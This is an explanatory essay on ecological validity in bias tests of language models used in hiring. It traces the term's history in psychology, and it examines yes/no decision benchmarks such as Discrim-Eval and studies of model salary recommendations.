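# Ecological validity in tests of language-model bias: do yes/no decisions and salary predictions predict real outcomes?

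## What is ecological validity, and why is it asked of tests for bias?

Employers increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help sort job applicants. Researchers want to know whether these models disadvantage people by race or gender. In one common test, a researcher invents an applicant, describes them to the model and asks, "Should this applicant get an offer, yes or no?" She then changes the name, asks again, and after many repetitions compares the share of yes answers across groups.

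Suppose a recruiter has 200 résumés for one opening. He has a model rank them against the job advertisement and summarise the best few in a paragraph each, and then he decides whom to phone. The model never gives a yes or a no. It could harm an applicant only by ranking her 40th, for example, or by summarising her career a little flatly.

Ecological validity is how closely a test's materials, task and setting match those of the situations where people apply its result. The yes/no question has little ecological validity as a test of the recruiter's use. How much this mismatch matters depends on whether a model that favours one group in its yes/no answers also favours that group in its rankings and summaries, and whether anyone loses a job as a result.

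### Harms, proxies and kinds of validity

The yes/no question is a *simplified test*, a bias test that reduces the model's output to one short answer, such as a verdict, a rating, a salary or a single word. A *task-based test* has the model do work that people actually give it, such as ranking and summarising those 200 résumés.

Tests for bias try to detect harm to a group. *Allocational harm* is unfairly withholding resources such as jobs or loans from the group. *Representational harm* is portraying the group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaving it out. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, point out that much research covers representational harm in language models, but allocational harm remains understudied, even though it is the main harm at stake in decisions like hiring.

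Part of the reason is surely that allocational harm is harder to see. A demeaning sentence appears in the model's output, but a lost job happens later, where a researcher who has only the model to work with cannot observe it. So she uses a *proxy*, a measure that takes the place of the outcome she cares about, such as the gap in yes answers. She usually also has in mind a *construct*, the thing she wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as "gender bias in hiring".

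Suppose the test finds that a model answers yes for men more often than for women. *External validity* is whether that result holds for people, models, settings or tasks other than the ones tested, such as another company's model, or nursing jobs instead of software jobs. *Predictive validity* is how well the score forecasts a separately measured outcome. The gap in yes answers would have predictive validity for interviews if models with larger gaps also led recruiters to interview fewer women. *Ecological validity*, in the sense given above, is how closely the test resembles the recruiter's situation, and researchers can judge it before collecting any answers.

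People also use "ecological validity" for the other two, so it is hard to tell what a critic is asking for. Much of this confusion comes from the term's history.

### Brunswik's correlation

About eighty years ago, Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, gave the name "ecological validity" to the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates, rather than to resemblance. He studied how people judge things they cannot observe directly. In an example from Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, someone guessing a stranger's age must rely on cues such as hair colour, skin and posture. Grey hair usually goes with age, but not always. Wolf (2005), in *Brunswik’s original lens model*, quotes Brunswik's description of ecological validity as "a statistical concept based on the principles of contingency or correlation".

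In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) gives an example of such numbers from one of his own studies. An assistant stopped a university student at random points in her daily routine and recorded the size of whatever she was looking at and the size of its image on her retina. Over 93 such situations, the correlation between object size and retinal size was 0.70 (on a logarithmic scale), so bigger things tended to cast bigger images. But when Brunswik left out objects smaller than 10 centimetres, the correlation over the remaining 59 situations fell to 0.14, because the size of an image also depends on the object's distance. For these larger objects, retinal size alone was a nearly worthless guide to real size. The student still judged sizes very accurately, with a correlation of about 0.99 between her estimates and the true sizes over the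 full sample.

The student's eyes did not change when the small objects were left out. A coefficient of this sort describes an environment, so it can drop sharply when the range of situations changes. It also measures only prediction, since a cue need not resemble what it predicts. In Brunswik's usage, the ecological validity of a yes/no answer in a bias test would be its correlation with what happens to applicants, and it would not matter that the question is artificial.

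Brunswik was concerned about artificial experiments, but he used a separate term, "representative design", for the remedy. In the rat studies of his day, food might always be behind the black door and never behind the white one, so door colour predicted food perfectly, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. He wanted researchers to define the set of situations they meant to draw conclusions about and then sample from it, as they already sampled people. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) states the underlying rule strictly: researchers may generalise only to the kinds of circumstances or objects they have sampled.

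### From prediction to resemblance

Later psychologists merged the two ideas, and by the 1970s they used "ecological validity" to mean a quality that laboratory experiments lacked. Ulric Neisser, a cognitive psychologist, wrote in 1976 that the concept was a reminder to researchers that an experiment's artificial situation "may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways" (quoted in Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020, *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*). Two years later he told a conference on memory that a century of laboratory work had produced little of interest. According to Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, one of his main complaints was that experimenters could not expect their findings to apply to daily life, because they had people memorise unrelated words and digits, which hardly anybody does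 outside the laboratory.

The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner had a similar complaint about his own field, which he described as the study of "the strange behavior of children in strange situations with strange adults". He was at first attracted to the everyday-life sense of ecological validity, but *Toward an Experimental Ecology of Human Development* (Bronfenbrenner, 1977) rejects it as too simplistic and scientifically unsound, because it judges a study by its location regardless of the research question. Because a laboratory is unfamiliar to a mother and child, it is better than their home for studying how they interact in an unfamiliar place, but it can badly mislead researchers about how they normally interact. He cites work in which infants at home smiled at and reached for their fathers more than their mothers, but did the reverse in the laboratory.

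His own definition is that a study is ecologically valid if the environment, as the subjects experience it, has the properties that the investigator supposes it to have. To check this, he says, researchers who treat laboratory behaviour as representative of behaviour elsewhere must produce evidence of an empirical relation between the two. They therefore have to show that one predicts the other, which is fairly close to Brunswik's original idea.

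### Valid for which setting?

The everyday-life sense prevailed anyway. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now defines ecological validity as the degree to which a research context is indicative of, or generalises to, real-world environments. This definition covers both resemblance and generalisation. The same entry criticises researchers for treating the term as a box to tick in their own work and using it to attack other people's.

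Holleman and colleagues go further, arguing that the popular concept is ill-formed because researchers who invoke it seldom say which setting they mean or what criteria they used to judge the match. They trace the problem to a dispute in the 1890s. Edward Thorndike had studied learning by shutting cats in boxes that opened with a latch. Wesley Mills objected that a cat in a small enclosure cannot act naturally, and Thorndike replied that Mills had not criticised anything concrete about the situations and "simply names them unnatural". Holleman and colleagues also quote Hammond, who called phrases like "real world" "low-grade escape mechanisms" that spare a researcher from defining the conditions to which a result should apply. They advise researchers to name the setting. In their own field, which studies where people look during social encounters, they would rather read about "cake-baking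 attention" and "waiting-room attention" than about attention in the real world.

The encyclopedia entry treats the drift in meaning as less of a problem, because ideas evolve and a field can keep using a term whose meaning has changed. That seems right about the word, but the complaint about unnamed settings still stands, and it applies fully to hiring. A recruiter might paste résumés into a chatbot, a company's software might rank applicants automatically with no written output, and a small employer might ask a chatbot what to pay a new bookkeeper. A salary question is nearly identical to the third use but far from the first two. Because hiring includes such different settings, no bias test is ecologically valid for hiring in general.

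*Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) defines ecological validity as the degree to which a bias test aligns with the task that the research question is about. The paper illustrates the need for it with two published results that seem to conflict. In one, language models consistently paired male names with historically male jobs and female names with historically female ones (John with surgeon, Emily with nurse). In the other, a model gave equivalent scores to men's and women's résumés of comparable quality. Both tests are simplified, but the résumé test is much closer to what an employer might do. It should presumably get more weight in research on hiring, though the name-job test might be better for studying which stereotypes models absorb.

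### The argument against accept/reject and salary tests

In January 2025 Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant turned these concerns on the existing studies of hiring discrimination by language models. Their argument takes up only a couple of paragraphs of their introduction. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes roughly as follows:

1. We study harm from language models in order to learn what happens to people when someone puts a model to use.
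2. A study can tell us this if it uses realistic scenarios and tasks that match actual use, or if it uses a proxy that researchers have proved to be predictive of real outcomes.
3. Accept/reject decisions and salary figures do not match the way people use generative models.
4. Nobody has shown that these answers predict real outcomes.
5. Therefore, studies that rely on them give an incomplete assessment of harm.

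Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant state outright that the tests don't match actual use, but they are more careful about prediction, saying that highly simplified set-ups "may fail to predict real-world outcomes". Evidence is missing here, and yes/no answers may predict those outcomes perfectly well without anybody having checked. The existing studies could therefore all be correct about what they measured and still leave a recruiter uninformed. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant also acknowledge that researchers like the simple formats because they are easier to run and evaluate. Counting yes answers takes no judgement, unlike deciding whether two summaries of the same career differ in a way that matters.

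The claim about actual use is the easiest one to dispute, because employers use models in different ways. A company could build a screening tool that sends each résumé to a model and tells it to answer "accept" or "reject", and for that company the yes/no question would be the realistic task. So the premise holds for the uses the paper covers, ranking and summarising, but has to be checked again for any other.

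A deeper problem with the second premise is that it requires proof that a proxy is predictive but accepts a realistic task without such proof. Bronfenbrenner's objection applies here too. He questioned the "automatic grant of scientific legitimacy" to research merely because it takes place in a real-life situation. A test that copies the recruiter's task shows what the model produces in that task, but not what the recruiter then does with the output.

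Making tests resemble real uses is also not enough in practice. Language models are general-purpose tools, and as Morehouse and colleagues observe, no one can test every use. Some tests will always have to stand in for untested uses, and only evidence that they predict outcomes in those uses can justify relying on them.

### Resemblance without prediction, and the reverse

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem when they asked whether pencil-and-paper tests show how a patient will cope with cooking or shopping. *EPELI*, a paper on a virtual-reality test of everyday behaviour, explains the terms they use for two aspects of ecological validity. "Verisimilitude" is how closely a test resembles the corresponding real situation, and "veridicality" is how far its results reflect or predict performance in everyday life.

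Memory research has good examples of artificial experiments whose results hold in everyday settings. In the 1890s Adolf Jost had people learn nonsense syllables. Those who spread 24 repetitions over twelve days recalled three times as much as those who crammed them into three. Kvavilashvili and Ellis note that later researchers found the same advantage for spaced practice in classroom lessons and among postal workers learning to type postcodes. They conclude that Jost's experiment was no less ecologically valid than the more lifelike studies that followed. But nobody could know this until those later studies had been done.

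In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, a combative reply to Neisser, Banaji and Crowder (1989) argue that lifelike methods do not guarantee general conclusions and can make them harder to reach. Their example is early research on whether people remember pleasant things better than unpleasant ones. Studies of real memories, such as those of a Christmas vacation, typically found that they do, but studies using material made in the laboratory found that people remember both kinds better than neutral material. The result for real memories may have arisen because people go over happy memories more often of their own accord, and the studies could not separate this from the effect of pleasantness itself.

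The two properties are still related. Psychologists have found that a measure predicts better when it is as specific as the thing it should predict. In a study that Morehouse and colleagues cite, people's implicit attitudes toward Afrocentric hair predicted their responses to a workplace case about hair discrimination better than their general attitudes toward Black people did. This gives some reason to expect a résumé-ranking test to predict who gets interviewed better than a word-pairing test would, but someone would still have to measure whether it does.

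In bias tests, too, realism and predictive accuracy don't always go together. A bare yes/no question might forecast a model's rankings very well if the same learned association between names and competence drives both. A faithful copy of the ranking task might not forecast interviews at all if recruiters read all 200 résumés regardless of the order. A single study can also use both kinds of evidence. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose realistic tasks for their experiments, but scored the summaries with automated proxies such as reading ease and how positive the wording is. They checked these proxies against the preferences of human-resources staff, which is predictive evidence, although preferring one summary to another is not the same as deciding to hire.

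## How do yes/no decision tests work, and what have they found?

Many yes/no tests of language models copy the design or reuse the questions of *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, December 2023). The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, asked the company's model Claude 2.0 to make 70 decisions about invented people, from granting a mortgage to going on a date. Claude 2.0 is long outdated, but researchers still use the questions, which Anthropic released as a dataset called Discrim-Eval. For example, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026) used them to evaluate training models to ignore race and gender.

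Tamkin and colleagues accept that auditing models in real applications would give the best evidence, but they give three reasons for using hypothetical decisions. Partnerships with the organisations that use models take a lot of work, so a study could cover only a few uses. Experiments on real applicants raise privacy and ethical problems. Audits also cannot cover uses that do not exist yet.

The last reason seems to me the best one, because a developer who waits for banks to adopt a model before testing its loan decisions will discover any discrimination only after it has affected someone. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant's demand that tasks match actual use can't be met before banks start using the model. Tamkin and colleagues also describe their method as a complement to real-world studies, so the two papers conflict less than they might appear to.

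### Building the questions

The researchers gave a language model a few examples of decisions about a person, such as whether to grant bail or a loan, and asked it for more until they had 96 topics. For each topic, the model wrote a template, which is a paragraph about a person with blanks for age, race and gender, ending in a yes/no question. The researchers asked for cases that leaned towards yes but included some reason to say no, and in which "yes" was the good outcome for the person.

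They then read all 96 templates and removed those that broke the rules. For example, they removed templates about children because filling in the ages would have produced a 90-year-old child. Seventy templates remained, including 18 about business, 17 about government and law, and 11 about finance. Only two are about making a job offer. In one of these, a firm must decide whether to hire an accountant who has an excellent degree and glowing references but little experience, and who would need a lot of training.

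The explicit version of the test fills the blanks in each of the 70 templates with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100), three genders and five races. This gives 135 versions of each template, or 9,450 prompts in total. The implicit version replaces the words for race and gender with a name, such as Jalen Washington, and matching pronouns, but keeps the age as a number.

### From "yes" to a score

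Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tamkin and colleagues end their prompt with an unfinished answer that stops just before the "yes" or "no", then read the probabilities of those two words. This gives them a graded measure from a single query, whereas a researcher who could see only the written answers would have to ask the same question many times.

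They rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to one, and convert the result to log odds:

$$p = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} \qquad\qquad \text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even chance of "yes" has log odds of 0. The *discrimination score* for a group is the difference between its log odds and those of a baseline person, a 60-year-old white man. A positive score means that the model favours the group relative to him. A score of +1 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.72, and what that does to the probability depends on where it started:

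| Baseline chance of "yes" | Baseline odds | Odds after a score of +1 | New chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 95% | 19 | 51.6 | about 98% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.143 | about 12.5% |

Tamkin and colleagues chose this scale because percentages hide favouritism near the extremes. If the baseline person already has a 95% chance, no group can do more than 5 points better. But readers can't convert a score into a number of people affected without knowing the baseline, and whether any one applicant's verdict changes also depends on where the user sets the cut-off.

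The researchers fit a mixed-effects regression to thousands of answers to get one score per group. It predicts the log odds of "yes" from the person's age, gender and race, using one set of effects shared by all 70 decisions. These shared effects are the discrimination scores. The regression also allows each decision its own overall tendency toward "yes" and its own departures from the shared effects, since a visa may be harder to get than a refund, and age may matter more for one than the other. Averaging the differences over the templates gave very similar numbers, so the scores depend little on the use of regression.

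### What Claude 2 did

When the prompts stated race and gender outright, Claude 2 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every non-white group over white people. It disfavoured people over 60 compared with younger ones. The pattern largely held across decisions. It also held when the prompts were rewritten in the first person, as bulleted lists or with typing errors, though emotional wording made the effects larger.

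Tamkin and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. One possibility they raise is that training meant to counteract racism and sexism overgeneralised, making the model favour the groups the training was meant to protect.

When names replaced labels, the advantages by race and gender were much smaller, though still statistically significant for every group except Black people. The reason is unclear, because human raters linked only 58% of the Black names to the intended race and 39% of the non-binary names to the intended gender. The model may have treated those groups more equally, or the names may just have been weak demographic cues.

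Tamkin and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding instructions to the prompt. Two worked especially well. One warned that discriminating in either direction would have legal consequences. The other said that the person's details appeared only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if it had seen a redacted profile. Each cut the average score to about 0.15, while the new decisions kept a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones. (Similar instructions have since failed in richer hiring prompts.)

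That correlation compares the new answers with the model's original answers, which already reflected race and gender. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used a better comparison, the same model's answers when the prompt leaves out race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed from these blind answers by an average of 3.85 units of log odds with no special instruction, 4.64 when it was told to ignore race and gender, and 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided had it not known them.

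The instructions shrank the gaps between groups, at least partly. But they also shifted the answers for everyone, and GPT-4.1 became more likely to say yes when told to ignore race and gender. Correlation can stay high despite such a shift, because raising every answer by the same amount doesn't change it. A lender who added such an instruction might treat groups more equally but also approve loans that the model would have refused if it hadn't known the applicants' race and gender.

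### Checking the questions

Tamkin and colleagues paid people to rate a sample of the questions on a five-point scale. The raters gave an average of 4.76 to the statement that a question was well written, sensible and free of formatting errors, and 4.83 to the statement that "yes" was the better outcome for the person. The paper lists this exercise among its attempts to improve external validity, which seems generous. Nobody asked the raters whether a lender would put such a question to a model, or checked whether the answers predict any lender's decisions, so the ratings are not evidence of predictive validity.

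The sample also covered only 29 of the 70 templates. Christian and Mazor reviewed the whole explicit dataset and found many problems. In two questions, "yes" is bad for the person, because one asks whether to block a caller and the other whether to suspend an account permanently. Another question applies the specified gender to the therapist and the specified race to the patient. Some ages are implausible, such as a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher who has held home insurance for many years.

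A more serious problem is that Tamkin and colleagues had a language model fill in the blanks and tidy up the grammar, and it often changed other words too. Christian and Mazor sorted the prompts into sets of five that should have differed only in race, and in 91% of the sets something else differed as well. In one question about joining the military, the 60-year-old white woman is "elderly" and the 60-year-old Hispanic woman is "young". Some of the apparent effect of race could therefore come from these other changes in wording.

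Christian and Mazor did not retest Claude 2, so it is unclear how much this affected its scores. They built a clean version with 65 decisions, in which only race, gender and the related grammar vary. On this version, both GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model still favoured Black people, and the Qwen model also favoured women. Sloppy wording therefore can't fully explain results of this kind.

Tamkin and colleagues list seven limitations of their study, two of which bear directly on ecological validity. They tested paragraph-long descriptions, whereas real users might supply résumés or medical records or hold a conversation. They also looked only at the model's decision, not at its influence on a human who makes the final decision. The study left out characteristics such as religion and health, and did not examine combinations such as being both Black and female. Having a model write the questions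 may have narrowed the range of uses, names are imperfect signals, and small changes in phrasing might still alter the results. Tamkin and colleagues say that doing well on their test is not "sufficient grounds" for using a model in high-risk decisions.

### The rerun on GPT-4

In the month the paper came out, Bai, Wang and colleagues put the 70 decisions to GPT-4, and they reported "minimal differential treatment" in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). The figures are in the supporting tables for *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, by the same four researchers. With explicit labels, the rate of yes answers was 90.3% for women, 89.5% for men and 90.0% for non-binary people. It ranged from 89.2% for white people to 90.8% for Black people, and from 88.4% for the oldest people to 91.1% for people in their thirties.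 With names, the rates for every race and gender were between 88.5% and 89.2%.

GPT-4 may have been less biased than Claude 2, but I don't think these numbers can show that. The small differences run in the same direction as Claude 2's, with white people and the oldest people at the bottom. These are also percentages of "yes" answers, whereas Tamkin and colleagues compared log odds. When a model says yes about 90% of the time, many questions probably get a "yes" whoever the person is. If the probability of a "yes" on one of those questions rose from 95% to 98%, the count of "yes" answers would hardly change, so GPT-4 could have been similarly biased without the percentages showing it.

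Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 tasks in which it could not say yes to everyone. In one, it wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate and recommended one for a secretarial job and the other for an executive job. It was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial job. Bai and colleagues chose this design because psychologists have found that people's implicit biases predict their choices between two candidates better than their judgements of each candidate alone.

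Newer models show a similar pattern, though in a different direction. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for outcomes such as a promotion or a mortgage, and ran each pair twice with the genders swapped. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models also preferred women when they compared two résumés, but came closer to parity when they rated each résumé by itself. A yes/no test also judges each candidate separately, so it could miss a preference that appears only when candidates compete.

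### Results on newer models

Some later tests found the same pattern as the Claude 2 test. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reports a yes/no decision test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. When the prompts stated the demographics explicitly, both models favoured younger people, women and African Americans. The models answered many questions with a near-certain "yes" or "no" whatever the demographics. On questions with less extreme answers, changing "male" to "female" in Dutch raised GPT-3.5's likelihood of a "yes" by 10.61% on average.

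*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) found that models can do well on decisions and badly on other gender-bias tasks. It tested 12 models on a set of tasks that includes the Discrim-Eval questions, which it scored by the largest gap in "yes" rates between genders. For decision-making, which also covers two hiring tasks, eleven models got an A, the top mark, and GPT-4o got a B. None got better than a C for creative writing, where they wrote a disproportionate number of female characters and mostly put the male ones in stereotypically male roles.

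Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, question whether the scores measure a response to demographics. Language models often change their answers when a question is reworded. So for each demographic change, they made a paraphrase that altered about as many tokens and kept the meaning. They ran the 70 explicit decisions on two sizes of Llama 3.1. On the larger model, changing the person from white to Black raised the log odds of "yes" by 1.00, which would normally count as a big effect. But none of the 14 demographic changes they tried, on either model, altered the answers significantly more than its matched paraphrase did.

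This is a good control that the original study lacked, but it doesn't quite rule out bias. Yang and colleagues' tests here measure how much the answers change and ignore the direction. Suppose paraphrases push some answers up and others down by one unit, while changing the race pushes nearly all of them up by one unit. The two changes would be equally large, but only the second would consistently help one group. Elsewhere in the paper, a test that accounts for direction detects clear gender bias in how models guess occupations from biographies. Yang and colleagues also note that they reanalysed the benchmark on different models, so they have not contradicted the Claude 2 result.

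*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models in these studies. It applied ten bias tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. One test was a small reimplementation of Discrim-Eval for gender. On its scale, where positive numbers favour men, the models' scores ranged from −0.09 to +0.13 and averaged zero. The effects on individual questions were large but cancelled out because they went in opposite directions.

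Guey and colleagues also checked reliability by splitting the questions in half and comparing how the models ranked on each half. If anything, the two rankings tended to be reversed, so the score couldn't be used to tell which model was more biased. The researchers also ran their own hiring test, which required the models to choose between equal candidates. The models clearly favoured women on average (−0.37), though Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose. These figures are rough because each test had at most 40 questions.

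### What a near-zero score means

Suppose a developer runs Discrim-Eval on a new model and gets scores near zero for every group. Averaged over these questions and with these demographic cues, changing the group barely changes the model's probability of answering "yes". A score of −1 for Black people would have been a warning of broad bias before any bank or employer used the model, and the developer can now rule out bias that broad on questions like these.

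She can't conclude that the model treats groups equally in each decision. If it favours men for scholarships and women for mortgages by the same amount, the two biases average to zero, but applicants for both still face unequal treatment. She would need to look at each decision separately, which the regression of Tamkin and colleagues allows.

She should also check how often the model answers yes. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate when they act, one model approved 93.8% of borderline loan applicants and showed no group difference. The researchers count this as evidence against a large effect, but say it is weak evidence about a medium-sized one. They give even less weight to the lack of a difference in medical triage, because the model escalated only 18.8% of borderline cases, which left little room for a decision to flip.

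The type of cue also matters. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests whether models that judge other systems' outputs change their verdicts when one sentence stating an identity is added. These sentences changed the verdicts no more than a neutral sentence did. The researchers warn that this doesn't show fair treatment because the cue is artificial, whereas real inputs reveal identity through things like names and dialect. They say nobody should use their tests to certify a judge as fair.

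A near-zero score on Discrim-Eval leaves most of the question unanswered for the recruiter with 200 résumés, because the test describes one person at a time, in a single paragraph. A model could get a perfect score and still favour some group when candidates compete or when it reads a whole career history, which could lead the recruiter to phone the wrong people.

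## What do salary predictions and hiring ratings measure?

A yes/no test can miss a bias when the model says yes to nearly everyone. Asking for a number, such as a salary or a rating out of five, can help because the number can shift slightly where a yes/no answer would stay the same. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) uses numbers for this reason. It suggests that an earlier study may have found no racial or gender bias in how models matched résumés to jobs because its yes/no outcome was too coarse.

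A salary prediction is harder to interpret than a yes/no hiring decision. In a hiring test, "yes" is good for the applicant. But if a model answers "$65,000" when someone asks about a lawyer's pay, the figure could be a guess at what she will earn, a suggestion to her employer about what to offer, or a suggestion to her about what to ask for. A gap between the figures for men and women means something different in each case.

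### Forty names and 42 prompts

Salinas and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user wants advice about a named person, such as how much to offer her for a bicycle, how likely she is to win a chess match, or what starting salary to offer her. They wrote 14 such situations at three levels of detail, for 42 prompts. They tried each prompt with 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women, such as Lakisha Washington and Hunter Becker, and ran every combination 100 times, for 168,000 answers. The main model was a preview version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old, so the figures don't describe current models.

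In most situations the answers were worse for Black people's and women's names, and they were worst overall for Black women's names. The gaps could be large when the prompt contained little information. GPT-4 suggested an average opening offer of $226 for an unspecified bicycle if the seller had a white man's name and $61 if the seller had a Black woman's name. When the prompt gave the bicycle's model, year and $500 guide price, the averages were $396 and $393.

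The salary prompts are more relevant here. The user is hiring for a mid-size firm and asks what initial offer to make to a security guard, a software developer or a lawyer. These are the averages for the lawyer:

| Details in the prompt | Men's names | Women's names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | $83,218 | $79,580 | $3,638 |
| With years of experience | $70,900 | $65,665 | $5,235 |
| With experience and a prior salary of $128,000 | $128,990 | $129,595 | −$605 |

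Adding the lawyer's experience to the prompt widened the gap, and adding a prior salary removed it. Race did not always affect offers the same way gender did. In the name-only prompt, offers were slightly higher for Black men's names than for white men's ($83,950 against $82,485).

Salinas and colleagues conclude that a numeric anchor is usually enough to remove the disparity. This is true in their test, which varies only the candidate's name and gives every candidate the same prior salary. Such a test can't detect a disparity that comes from the anchor itself. If women in a real applicant pool earned less in their last jobs, their anchors would be lower, and a model that stays close to the anchor would reproduce that gap in its offers.

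Results from one house-buying prompt suggest how the gaps may arise. When Salinas and colleagues added the house's size and location, GPT-4 began to suggest lower offers to Black sellers than to white ones, by about $27,000 on average. Some answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. So at least sometimes, the model used the seller's name as evidence about the market, as a forecaster would, although the user had asked what to offer.

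### Salaries compared with labour statistics

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, both now long outdated, for hiring choices and salaries, so we can check whether one predicts the other. The researchers used 320 first names that strongly signal gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups.

For the hiring choice, the researchers gave the model a job title and eight names, one from each combination of race and gender. They told it that the candidates had similar education and experience and instructed it to pick one. For the salary, they had the model act as a hiring manager and recommend annual pay for one candidate at a time. One version of the prompt gave only the name and job title. The other added a short biography, which the researchers had taken from a collection of real ones and stripped of gendered words. They paired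 every name with each of 20 biographies per occupation, so the biographies could not account for differences in recommended pay between names.

The two kinds of answer pointed in different directions. The table shows how often white women's and Black men's names came out ahead or behind, with the salary columns taken from the version with biographies:

| Model and names | Most often chosen (of 40 occupations) | Offered more than white men (of 28) | Offered less than white men (of 28) |
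|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, white women | 28 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5, Black men | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Llama 3, white women | 26 | 3 | 16 |
| Llama 3, Black men | 2 | 16 | 2 |

The salary figures alone would wrongly suggest that these models prefer to hire Black men over white women. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the models chose between names alone but set these salaries after reading a biography. But Llama 3's salary offers and hiring choices also conflict on gender when no biographies are used. It offered women less in 11 of the 12 occupations with a statistically significant gap, yet favoured women's names when it had to choose whom to hire.

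The salary gaps were also small. With biographies, the significant gaps between men and women averaged 0.73% for GPT-3.5 and 1.17% for Llama 3. Without biographies, the averages were 1.13% and 3.75%, but fewer occupations had a significant gap. Adding biographies produced many more answers, which made small differences easier to detect, so the number of significant results is a poor guide to the size of a bias.

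Nghiem and colleagues then compared the salaries with US data. Across 18 occupations, the models' median figures correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 with actual median earnings. A model can achieve a high correlation just by knowing which occupations pay more, for example that lawyers earn more than teachers. The average error was still between 16% and 26%, depending on the model and the prompt.

In 16 occupations, men's and women's median earnings differed by an average of 13%, while the models' recommended salaries differed by about 1% or less. The models' gaps by race and gender combined were also much narrower than those in the labour market. Hispanic women earn 59% as much as white men and Asian men earn 122% as much, but the models' averages for all eight groups were within about five percentage points of each other.

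Part of this difference is to be expected. The 13% gap is between all the men and all the women in an occupation, who may differ in experience, employer and much else, whereas the models saw identical biographies. An accurate forecast for an equally qualified man and woman would probably show a gap smaller than 13%, though it is hard to tell from these data how much smaller.

### Three readings of one figure

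Nghiem and colleagues asked the models for recommendations but also scored them against the labour market, as if they were forecasts. A 1% gap, far below the market's 13%, is a good result if the figures are recommendations to an employer, but it may be an error if they are forecasts.

An invented example makes the conflict clearer. Suppose that all the bookkeepers in a town do the same work equally well, but employers pay the men $52,000 and the women $47,000. Two models each give a figure for Mark and Maria, who are equally qualified:

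| | Figure for Mark | Figure for Maria | Error as a forecast | Pay gap if the employer follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $52,000 | $47,000 | none | $5,000 |
| Model B | $49,500 | $49,500 | $2,500 each | none |

A *forecast* predicts what a person will earn. Model A's forecasts are all correct, and model B's are all wrong. If Maria wants to know whether the town's employers underpay women, model A is the one to use.

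*A recommendation to an employer* is an estimate of what a person should be paid. Used this way, model A is harmful because an employer who follows it will pay Maria $5,000 less than Mark for the same work. If most employers in the town follow model A, its forecasts will also stay accurate, because its recommendations help keep women's pay low.

*Advice to a job-seeker* is a response to the question "What should I ask for?" If Maria's employer would have agreed to $52,000 and model A tells her to open at $47,000, she loses $5,000 even though the employer treated her no differently from Mark. But if employers in the town withdraw their offers when women ask for more than $47,000, the lower figure might get her a job that she would lose by asking for as much as Mark. Whether unequal advice hurts the person who gets it depends on how employers react, which nobody can learn from the model's answers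 alone.

The right number can differ between the readings even without discrimination. An employer who expects to settle at $50,000 may open with $46,000, and an applicant with the same expectation may open with $55,000. Official earnings data are therefore not well suited to judging either opening figure.

Researchers who report a salary gap therefore need to say whom the figure is for. Salinas et al. and Nghiem et al. both wrote their salary prompts from the employer's side, so a gap between equally qualified candidates is a fairly direct sign of bias in a recommendation. It is much weaker evidence about who would get the job. An employer normally sets a salary after deciding to hire someone, so an applicant whom the model ranks 40th out of 200 never reaches that stage. One of Nghiem et al.'s prompts stated that the candidate had already passed the initial screening.

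### What chatbots advise people to ask for

When the user is a job-seeker, the salary figure is what she wanted from the model, so it doesn't have to stand in for another outcome. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant's objection that salary figures do not match actual use is wrong for this case. OpenAI's *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* reports that Americans send ChatGPT nearly three million messages a day about wages, compensation or earnings. Not all of these people are preparing for a negotiation. The trade publication HR Dive reports that 18% of the searches concerned entrepreneurship. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that people ask disproportionately about fields where pay is more uncertain or more negotiable. A suggested figure has the most room to change what someone asks for in those fields.

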